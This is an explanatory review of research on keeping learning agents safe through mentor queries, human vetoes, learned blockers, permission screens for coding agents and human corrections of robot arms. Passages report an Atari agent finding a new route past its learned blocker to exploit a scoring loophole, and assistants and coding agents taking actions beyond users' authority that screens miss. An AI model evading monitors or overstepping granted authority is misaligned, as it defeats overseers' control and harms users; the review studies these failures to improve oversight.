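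The third step is surprising because a robot can avoid catastrophe by standing still. But the agent never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including one chosen after the run. The proof uses payoffs that reflect how likely an action is to lead to particular states. To do almost as well as the mentor under all such payoffs, the agent must visit nearly the same range of states as the mentor would, so if the mentor cleans the office, the agent does too.

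If n numbers describe each state, the upper bounds on total regret and the number of queries over T steps both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 1 and 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives about a million queries and an average reward within 0.01 of the mentor's. The bounds are much weaker for larger n. The Open Ant robot observes 24 numbers, and with n = 24 the bound on the share of steps with a query wouldn't fall to 10% until about 10^50 steps. The robot might need far fewer queries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

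Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded demonstrations at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask for help across the whole range of situations. The agent also doesn't learn from its own rewards, so the theorem guarantees only that it will perform about as well as its mentor.

### Asking when possible worlds disagree

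An agent can also decide when to ask by keeping a list of hypotheses about how the world works and updating the probability of each, without measuring distances. Kosoy used this Bayesian approach with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor's behavior in it, and one of them must be true. The mentor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small probability ε of taking the best long-term action in every state.

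The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a limited time. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still under consideration gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent lets the mentor act instead. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, accepting the risk that it might drop the true one.

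The agent's uncertainty over N equally likely hypotheses starts at ln N, and each delegation is expected to reduce it by an amount on the order of ηε. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most about ln N/(ηε).

If the agent plans over a horizon of H steps, the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4) and the total regret as H^(3/4). At 100 million steps, these factors are 100 and a million, which means far fewer delegations than the distance-based theorem allows for the same regret. But the worst-case bounds also grow as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses make them about 1,000 times larger. Leaving other constants aside, the regret bound is then useful only if the horizon exceeds a trillion steps.

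In return, Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor never takes a dangerous route through the office but chooses among the safe ones at random. The agent can learn from the mentor which routes are safe and find the fastest through its own experience. The distance-based theorem guarantees only the mentor's average performance.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes much weaker assumptions about the environment. Its agent considers an infinite list of world models, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models.

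Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also lets the mentor act if its own worst-case value is zero, which means every plan it has might be ruinous.

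Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to cause an event that has never happened before. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, so this could protect against catastrophes even if, as Amodei and colleagues thought, there are too many to list.

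For each such event, the proof uses a second world model that is identical to the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. One such event is a wet mop touching an electrical outlet for the first time. No evidence can distinguish the two worlds beforehand, so if β is high enough, the second stays among the models the agent considers. The worst-case value of touching the outlet is then zero, so the agent either does something else or asks for help.

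The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave the twin. If w is 0.001, keeping this bound at 1% requires β = 0.99999. Letting the mentor act alone beforehand can raise w by ruling out other worlds. The protection also applies to harmless novelties, so the robot might never open a window unless its owner has done so first. It ends once the mentor has set a precedent, even an unwise one.

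Cohen and Hutter's guarantees don't include a limit on how many questions the agent asks before it becomes independent, and computing the agent's beliefs is intractable unless the list of worlds is very simple. The agent may also surpass its mentor, but the only proof of this is for a toy example. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

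### If the mentor is wrong or late

All of these results depend on the quality of the mentor. The distance-based guarantees say that the agent will be almost as safe as the mentor, which offers little protection if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no one can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent at all. Kosoy's condition is stricter, because it fails if even one action the mentor might take is a trap. The corrections in the Q-OIL study showed that experience alone doesn't make someone a reliable mentor, although a correction with a lower estimated value isn't the same as a step into a trap.

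*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) presents a method that learns to correct experts' answers while deciding which answers are worth requesting. Its regret bound includes the errors it makes before it has learned the right corrections. Allowing such errors is reasonable for ordinary predictions, but not when a robot would have to fall down the stairs to learn that its owner was wrong about them.

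A mentor can more easily say what they would do than judge whether the agent's plan is safe. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. This is a particular concern for systems that rely on a person to veto dangerous actions.

The theorems also assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. Waymo's cars wait seconds, and sometimes much longer, for a complete answer, and a robot sliding towards the stairs can't wait at all. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) therefore studies an agent with no mentor. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains and gets 0. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually with distance from that situation.

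An agent that tries the policy first and learns from the result can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Always abstaining can also do badly. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and every situation is 1,000 units from the familiar one. The policy might get a reward of 1 every time, or it might lose 999. Trying it once risks losing 999, while always abstaining may give up 1,000. Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can guarantee good results when every situation is this unfamiliar.

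Their own algorithm uses the policy only within a limited distance of the familiar situation, and stops using it wherever the evidence shows it does harm. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret approaches zero, although it learns very slowly when many numbers describe a situation. It learns nothing when it abstains. It also requires abstaining to always be safe, which it isn't for a robot carrying a heavy box or a car in moving traffic.

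### Can an agent tell what is unfamiliar?

The distance-based theorems assume a measure that puts two situations close together only if the mentor's answer for one is nearly as safe in the other. In the sequel, Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3-millimetre and 3.1-millimetre spots on X-rays, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, size alone would be a misleading measure, and a suitable one would have to place the two spots far apart. Similarly, a camera image of a wet floor may differ from one of a dry floor only by a faint shine.

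The agent must be able to find the distance to the nearest relevant query without error, though it doesn't have to construct the distance measure. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The Bayesian agents avoid the problem by assuming that the true world is on their list, which is no easier to check.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents judge when they need help. Each agent had mastered its training tasks in a grid world, a video game or a robot-arm simulation, and then faced unfamiliar versions of them. At every step, it either acted or handed control to an expert, and it could take control back later. The experts were programs, and the agents had no access to them during training. The score was the reward earned minus a penalty for each step under the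 expert's control, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

The agents couldn't practise with an expert, so the team had to choose among rules for asking for help without seeing the real test. They simulated the test on familiar tasks by training a weaker agent on only a few and using the original agent as the expert. They evaluated more than 2,600 rules produced by 23 methods in 19 environments.

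No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a near-optimal rule that Danesh and colleagues found by training directly on the test tasks with the expert present. They concluded that the rules were too simple, and that the rehearsal wasn't to blame. A badly timed request only lowered the score in these tests, whereas a robot at the top of the stairs has to recognise the danger the first time.

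## Can people veto dangerous actions, and can a model learn to do it for them?

Even if an agent can't tell when it needs help, a person who watches every action can stop the dangerous ones. The cleaning robot's owner could sit beside it and press a stop button whenever the wet mop moved towards an electrical outlet. But the owner would have to watch throughout training, which often takes millions of steps in reinforcement learning. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a model could learn a person's vetoes and then take over the watching.

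### Blocking an action before it happens

In their scheme, the person controls the connection between the agent and its environment:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the person looks at the current state and the proposal.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it and sends a safe action instead. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.
3. After a block, the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward, so it learns to propose such actions less often.
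4. The system records the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
5. A classifier called the blocker trains on these records to predict the person's decisions. Once it does well on records held back from training, it replaces the person.

The person's decisions about what to block define a catastrophe, so nobody has to define it in advance. Saunders and colleagues had in mind actions that are unacceptable even on the first day of training. For example, a learner driver may go too slowly but must never hit a pedestrian.

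The blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks those above a threshold. Because missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, the threshold can start very low and rise only until the agent can learn its task.

### Four hours of oversight in three games

Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on Atari games, choosing one kind of event in each game to count as a catastrophe. Two of the researchers watched the games at reduced speed, for about four hours per game. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

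| Game | Catastrophe | What happens after a block | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move, without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | 1 death per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

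Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking dangerous actions didn't seem to hold back learning, since the blocked agents earned more reward than agents that were penalized for catastrophes but could still cause them.

The comparison agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even when the penalty exceeded everything they could earn in an episode. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen no longer receives the penalties that taught it to do so. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the team switched off learning and made the agent always take its top choice. The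 blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

Several things made Pong easy. The blocker needs only the paddle's position and next move, so 120 examples of catastrophic actions were enough to train it. The agent also attempted these actions often from the start, which produced the examples quickly. And a last-moment change of direction always prevented the catastrophe. Such a change may not prevent the loss of a point, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, a veto won't help much once a robot is already falling down the stairs.

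The Pong blocker also worked, without retraining, on agents with other designs. One of these had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

### How the agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, where an agent can earn more points than on the harder second level. Reinforcement learning agents often discover this loophole, so the blocker had to prevent deaths that could earn the agent more points.

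An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of the trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new form. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker presumably missed the danger because this position looked unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to what it had been without oversight.

The agent tried many actions and repeated those that earned reward, so it was in effect searching for gaps in the blocker's training, and it could do this without knowing that the blocker existed. The blocker did well on the held-back records despite these gaps, because those records came from the agent's early behaviour.

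Some of the person's labels were also wrong. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained blocker cut the average death rate from 20 per 10,000 frames to 1. At that rate, there would still be about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

### Why rare catastrophes take so much labour

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a blocker with the formula

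C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations a person must watch for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the beginning, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching or more than 330 eight-hour working days. The blocker would have needed all that time to learn the same simple rule. Training a blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is well behaved, because the person spends nearly all of it watching safe behavior.

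A smaller version of this problem appeared in Space Invaders. After being blocked a few times, the agent stayed to the left of the first barrier, where it received no penalties, so it rarely produced examples involving the other two barriers. Collecting enough of these examples would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The team solved this by starting some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right of the screen.

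Other games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, have no such shortcut. A player there can die by walking off a ledge, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that contain ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames, and concluded that their version of the scheme wouldn't scale.

They suggested ways to reduce each part of the formula. Blockers could learn from fewer examples, perhaps with explanations of why an action was catastrophic. An agent could seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them. The person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, but then something else has to recognise every new danger and call the person back. Experiments on when agents should ask experts for help suggest that this is still hard.

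### When software agents ask permission

Vetoes are now part of everyday work with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. A wrong command can delete data or leak a password, so many of these agents ask the user before they act. The agents are mostly carrying out tasks rather than exploring to learn.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention.

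Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer normally would, and Anthropic has an interest in promoting its automatic alternative. These caveats explain the low overall rate more easily than the decline during a session.

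Programmers describe similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.7% of the 107 people who answered its questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%).

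One reason is the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session. Another is that prompts often lack the information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show the name of a script but not the instructions inside it. When Claude Code presents a whole plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they use a veto when they understand the question.

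Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, and blocked 53.9%. The model had flagged all seven cases of overreach, so a person had approved each one that went ahead in this group.

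A third group wrote standing rules beforehand and blocked only about 40%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Some of it was fairly harmless, such as a call to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment. Still, the result suggests that people shouldn't rely on "ask me first" as a safety rule.

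### Replacing the person's veto

A modern blocker can learn from approvals and denials, much as the Atari blocker did. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent with a small classifier that updates after each of the developer's decisions. After several approvals in one part of a project, the agent asks for approval less often there, and after several denials it asks more often. In a test with 11 file changes and a simulated cautious developer, it asked about all four changes that needed review and two that didn't. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. With a simulated permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions.

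This approach relies on people's approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, not a stable preference. A blocker trained on decisions like those of Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, would learn to approve such commands too. Checking the labels for 20 minutes, which corrected the mistakes in Road Runner, wouldn't correct this.

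Anthropic's auto mode instead uses a language model with written criteria. A fast filter, set to err towards blocking, checks commands and other risky actions, and a slower check reconsiders anything the filter flags. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

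In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers rejected only six that it allowed, so combining both vetoes would have raised the total to just 943. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those with auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

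The screen does much worse when the limits of a task are unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, and 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority got through. This was partly because the screen didn't check edits to files inside the project, which can have the same effect as a dangerous command. But even among the actions it checked, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

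A screen can also fail because a command's text doesn't show what it will do. "Clean the project" may delete temporary files in one folder and the only copy of the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CAPER, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment and gives an AI approver a short report of the effects. If the approver objects, CAPER restores the earlier state. Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER, while keeping the same AI models, reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0% on one set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on another, where the harm was hidden inside a tool.

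The report of effects also reduced false alarms. Each task with a hidden danger had a counterpart with the same command but a harmless tool. The approver blocked 61.8% of these counterparts without the report and only 1.0% with it. But CAPER can't undo effects outside the isolated environment, such as a message sent over the internet, so it has to cut off the network during the trial. A cleaning robot can't test actions this way, because nobody can restore an office to its earlier state after a short circuit.

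### One dangerous action in 10,000

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of the robot's actions is dangerous, and a screen catches every dangerous action but also flags 1% of safe ones. It would flag about 100 of the 9,999 safe actions, so the owner would investigate about 100 false alarms for each real danger. This kind of repetition made Anthropic's testers less careful.

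Anthropic reported that auto mode's fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. At the same rate of danger, that would mean about 850 false alarms for each dangerous action. The slower check reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.4%, or about 40 false alarms, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, often because it mistook something the user had said for permission. Reducing false alarms to one per dangerous action would require a rate of 0.01%. Sending blocked actions back to the agent makes false alarms much easier to tolerate, provided the agent has another safe way to continue.

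A screen's miss rate is also hard to measure when dangers are rare. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases, of which the screen missed about nine. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, collecting 52 cases would take about 520,000 actions. Even if the screen had caught all 52, its true miss rate could have been as high as about 6%.

### Adjusting caution after mistakes

So far, the people who built each screen have decided how cautious it should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a rule that adjusts caution automatically. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

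U(a) − λΔ(a)

where U is how useful the agent expects the action to be and λ is the level of caution. Several overseers, such as weaker AI models, score each action, and Δ is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a safe default, such as waiting. If mopping near an outlet has a usefulness of 0.9, waiting has 0.2 and Δ is 0.7, the robot mops when λ is below 1 and waits otherwise.

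After each action, the rule changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions cancel out one harmful one. Overman and Bayati proved that the average rate of harm ends up at or below α, even if the situations keep changing. The proof assumes that the default action is always harmless and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

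They tested the rule on 300 programming problems. An AI model wrote three solutions to each, and the most thorough one had a 50% chance of containing a planted security flaw. The rule accepted a flawed solution 5.0% of the time when the target was 5%, and 9.7% of the time when it was 10%. At the 5% target, the accepted solutions solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% for always choosing the most thorough solution and 12.0% for always choosing the least thorough. In a text adventure game, a 10% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, with only a small loss of reward.

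The rule works well for mistakes that people can tolerate at a known rate. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions for those. If the target were one harmful action in 10,000, it would take 9,999 safe actions to offset a single accident. More importantly, the rule increases caution only after harm has occurred. In the game, λ started at zero, and a robot that started this way near a staircase might have to fall before it became careful.

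## How much human correction does a robot need while it learns?

A veto stops a dangerous action, but the robot still has to find out what it should have done instead. If the cleaning robot's owner has a joystick as well as a stop button, they can steer the robot away from the electrical outlet and on to the next patch of floor. Taking over like this is called an intervention. It protects the office and gives the robot an example to learn from, so the owner should need to intervene less over time. Researchers usually track this decline with the intervention rate, the share of training steps during which a person is in control.

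### Learning a task in an afternoon

Most recent work in this area builds on a system called HIL-SERL or compares itself with it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train real robot arms from camera images. The person who supervises the arm holds a SpaceMouse, a kind of joystick that can move it in any direction. Training goes as follows:

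1. The person steers the arm for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 examples of anything else. A classifier trained on these becomes the success detector. It gives a reward of 1 when the task is finished and 0 otherwise.
2. The person demonstrates the whole task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises while the person watches. If it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the person takes over briefly and then hands control back.
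4. Meanwhile, a learning algorithm keeps updating the policy, using the demonstrations, the corrections and the robot's own attempts.

The algorithm is off-policy, which means that it can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, such as a person's. It trains a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the reward to come if the robot takes action a in state s. Training pushes the critic towards

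Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Because the only reward comes at the end, value spreads backwards from successful endings and shrinks by the factor γ at each step. If γ is 0.97, a state 10 steps from success is worth about 0.74 and a state 50 steps away about 0.22, so the policy has a reason to finish quickly.

Half of each training batch comes from a store of human data and half from a store of everything that happened during practice. Corrections go into both stores. If the human store holds 5,000 steps and the practice store holds 50,000, the algorithm uses each step of a correction 11 times as often as a step the robot took by itself.

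Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, a method that copies people's corrections and ignores the reward. Both methods had the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of corrections. The table shows six of the tasks, each tested in 100 attempts.

| Task | Training time | Success and time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Success and time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
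| Insert a memory module | 1.5 hours | 29%, 8.3 s | 100%, 4.8 s |
| Insert a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79%, 6.7 s | 100%, 3.3 s |
| Pick up a USB cable and plug it in | 2.5 hours | 26%, 13.4 s | 100%, 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41%, 20.3 s | 100%, 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79%, 16.1 s | 100%, 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2%, 9.1 s | 100%, 7.2 s |

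HIL-SERL also succeeded in every test of the remaining tasks, which took between one and two hours to learn. One of them was to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. That movement is too fast for anyone to correct, so the robot learned it from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

The robot needed corrections for some tasks but not others. When the team replaced corrections with more demonstrations, for a total of 200, success fell to 48% for the memory module and 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. The dashboard task needs constant small adjustments, and successful demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

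The delicate parts survived training, and the assembled computer started up afterwards. A low-level controller helped by making even random actions safe enough to try. Like the Open Ant's hardware, the controller protects only a machine in its own workspace.

### What it means when nobody steps in

HIL-SERL records what the person does during a takeover but doesn't use when they chose to step in as evidence. Expert Intervention Learning, an earlier method that Spencer and colleagues proposed in 2020, does. The robot's recent behaviour was probably bad if the supervisor takes over and probably good enough if they don't, and the method turns both kinds of evidence into constraints on the robot's value estimates. A later method, RLIF, penalises the robot for whatever it did just before a takeover, so the robot can learn from the takeover even if the correction itself was poor.

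The user study in *Q-OIL* suggests that people don't react to each bad action as it happens, which makes these inferences less reliable. Participants supervised a simulated arm through 24 training runs on three tasks. The researchers estimated the value of every state and action using a very good reference policy they had already trained for each task. The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but people tended to step in after the robot had stalled or slipped back.

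*Q-OIL* turns this finding into a model of the supervisor. It assumes a takeover is likely if the value of the robot's state has risen by less than a set amount over the last k steps, and unlikely otherwise. On held-out data, the model flagged 61% of the steps on which people intervened, compared with 45% for a model that looks for bad actions. But people intervened on only 17.5% of the steps it flagged. Even with a good estimate of the robot's progress, it is hard to predict when someone will lose patience. A moment without a takeover is therefore weak evidence about the robot's last action, since the supervisor may be giving the robot a few more seconds.

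### How good are the corrections?

Many of the corrections in this study were no better than the robot's own actions. After the average action in a correction, finishing the task would take 3.16 times as many steps as after the reference policy's action, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations. About 30% of the interventions left the robot further from its goal than when the person took over.

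The scores were based on the reference policy's own value estimates, so a sound but unusual strategy could score badly. Some corrections also conflict with the robot's plan without being wrong. For example, the robot may be learning to grasp an object from the right while the person always grasps it from the left. Either approach would work, but a mixture of the two might not.

One response is to treat a correction as a hint about where to explore. *Q-OIL* adds a small bonus to the reward for every step under human control. The policy then tries similar actions more often, and the task reward determines whether it keeps them. With a single critic, the bonus would also raise the estimated value of the mistakes that led to the takeover. A cleaning robot that earned a bonus whenever its owner pulled it back from the stairs could learn to drive towards them. The method avoids this by training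 two critics. The first learns only from the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of all later reward from the first, so the bonus can't raise the value of earlier actions.

With this approach, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections never completed the task. People controlled the robot for 18.1% of the training steps, compared with 25.2% for the other method.

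Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, take a different approach, copying people only where they act consistently. People pick up an object in much the same way each time, but their movements vary a lot when they try to hang it on a small hook. The method, SiLRI, fits a model of human behaviour that gives an average action β(s) and a spread for each state. It then trains the policy π to minimise

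[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s))

The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly, and the second favours copying people. The weight λ(s) rises when the policy strays further from the human average than the spread allows, and falls otherwise. At λ = 3, imitation has three quarters of the weight, and at λ = 0.3 it has less than a quarter. While the robot was learning to open a cabinet, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled near 0.3, so the robot mostly copied at first and then improved on what it had copied.

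After 15 minutes, SiLRI opened the cabinet in about 90% of attempts. HIL-SERL and another method took 10 to 20 minutes longer to reach that rate. After about an hour of training to hang up a decorative knot, SiLRI succeeded in every test and HIL-SERL in none. Zhao and colleagues gave the arm much more room than earlier studies had and let it rotate freely. HIL-SERL's earlier perfect scores therefore depended partly on a small workspace, which leaves the robot less to explore.

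Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat each correction as a preference comparison between the person's action and the one the robot had proposed. Training moves the policy towards the first and away from the second. A learned gate sets the strength of this push. Its target is

1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_person − Q_robot)))

where Q_person and Q_robot are the critic's values for the person's action and for what the robot would do now. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. If the values are 0.9 and 0.4, the target is 0.62. If the robot improves until they are reversed, it falls to 0.38, so old corrections lose influence as the robot overtakes them.

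In tests without human help, OHP-RL pushed a ball to its goal in 70% of attempts, compared with 46% for SiLRI and 36% for HIL-SERL. On moving a sandbag, the success rates were 68% for OHP-RL, 66% for SiLRI and 16% for HIL-SERL. When the sandbag training was repeated with a person who only moved the arm out of unsafe areas and didn't advance the task, SiLRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. Such corrections, like pulling a cleaning robot back from the stairs, show where the robot shouldn't be but not how to do its task, so a method that copies them closely will learn the wrong behavior.

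Corrections are especially clumsy on humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset has to match their whole body and both hands to the robot's pose before taking over. Even skilled operators then hesitate or pull the hands back while they adjust. The method divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, this adjustment period and the recovery, and applies a large penalty at the end of the adjustment period so that this fumbling doesn't count as good behaviour.

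It also trains its critic to be optimistic about mixed results. Suppose half of the attempts from a certain state end with a score of −100 and half with −500. An ordinary critic would learn the average, −300. A critic that weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates would learn −140, which is closer to what a good recovery can achieve. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns images and instructions into movements. It trains on all the data, with each stretch of actions labeled by whether the critic predicted it would help.

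Over three rounds of practice and correction, *ROVE* raised success from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. Copying the corrections with HG-DAgger made the robot worse than it had been with demonstrations alone. *ROVE* also had a higher average success rate than RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence. Both methods label actions by whether they help, but RECAP treats people's corrections as good examples.

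### When to hold back

Better algorithms can make up for some poor corrections, but people can also choose their moments better. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed learning, because the policy came to rely on help. They gave their operators this procedure:

- Steer the robot through the whole task for the first three to five episodes.
- If it later goes badly off course, leave it alone until the episode times out.
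- If it makes the same serious mistake twice in the same place, step in earlier next time, at the point where the mistake begins.
- After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

If a person always rescues a robot from its mistakes, the robot never learns what those mistakes lead to. Luo and colleagues also warn against regularly steering the robot all the way to success, especially early in training, because this makes the critic overestimate the value of the states along the way. They found that short corrections followed by practice without help worked better.

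Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody can follow their procedure strictly. The procedure also assumes that the robot can do no harm before the episode times out, which was reasonable because software kept the arm inside a box less than half a metre wide. The owner of a robot near a staircase has to step in the first time it heads for the stairs, and so may have to give corrections that slow its learning, unless a gate at the top makes it safe to wait.

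### Automating the rescue

If people mostly step in when progress stalls, software might be able to do the same. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to HIL-SERL that detects stalled progress and steers the robot back to a promising state.

The module measures progress with a value model trained on recorded episodes. The training labels rise evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful episode and stay at 0 throughout a failed one. On new recordings of insertion tasks, the model's average estimate was 0.53 for successful episodes and 0.09 for failed ones. While the robot trains, the module predicts the scene after the robot's next action and estimates that scene's value.

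A low value alone isn't a reason to step in, since it is normal early in a task or while the robot adjusts its grip. The module therefore looks at the trend over the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

V is the current value, ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and 0.005 is the progress expected at each step. The module takes over when its estimate of R reaches zero. If the value has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, R is about 0.02, so the module takes over. If the value has just dropped by 0.03 after seven rises of 0.015, R is still negative, and the robot continues.

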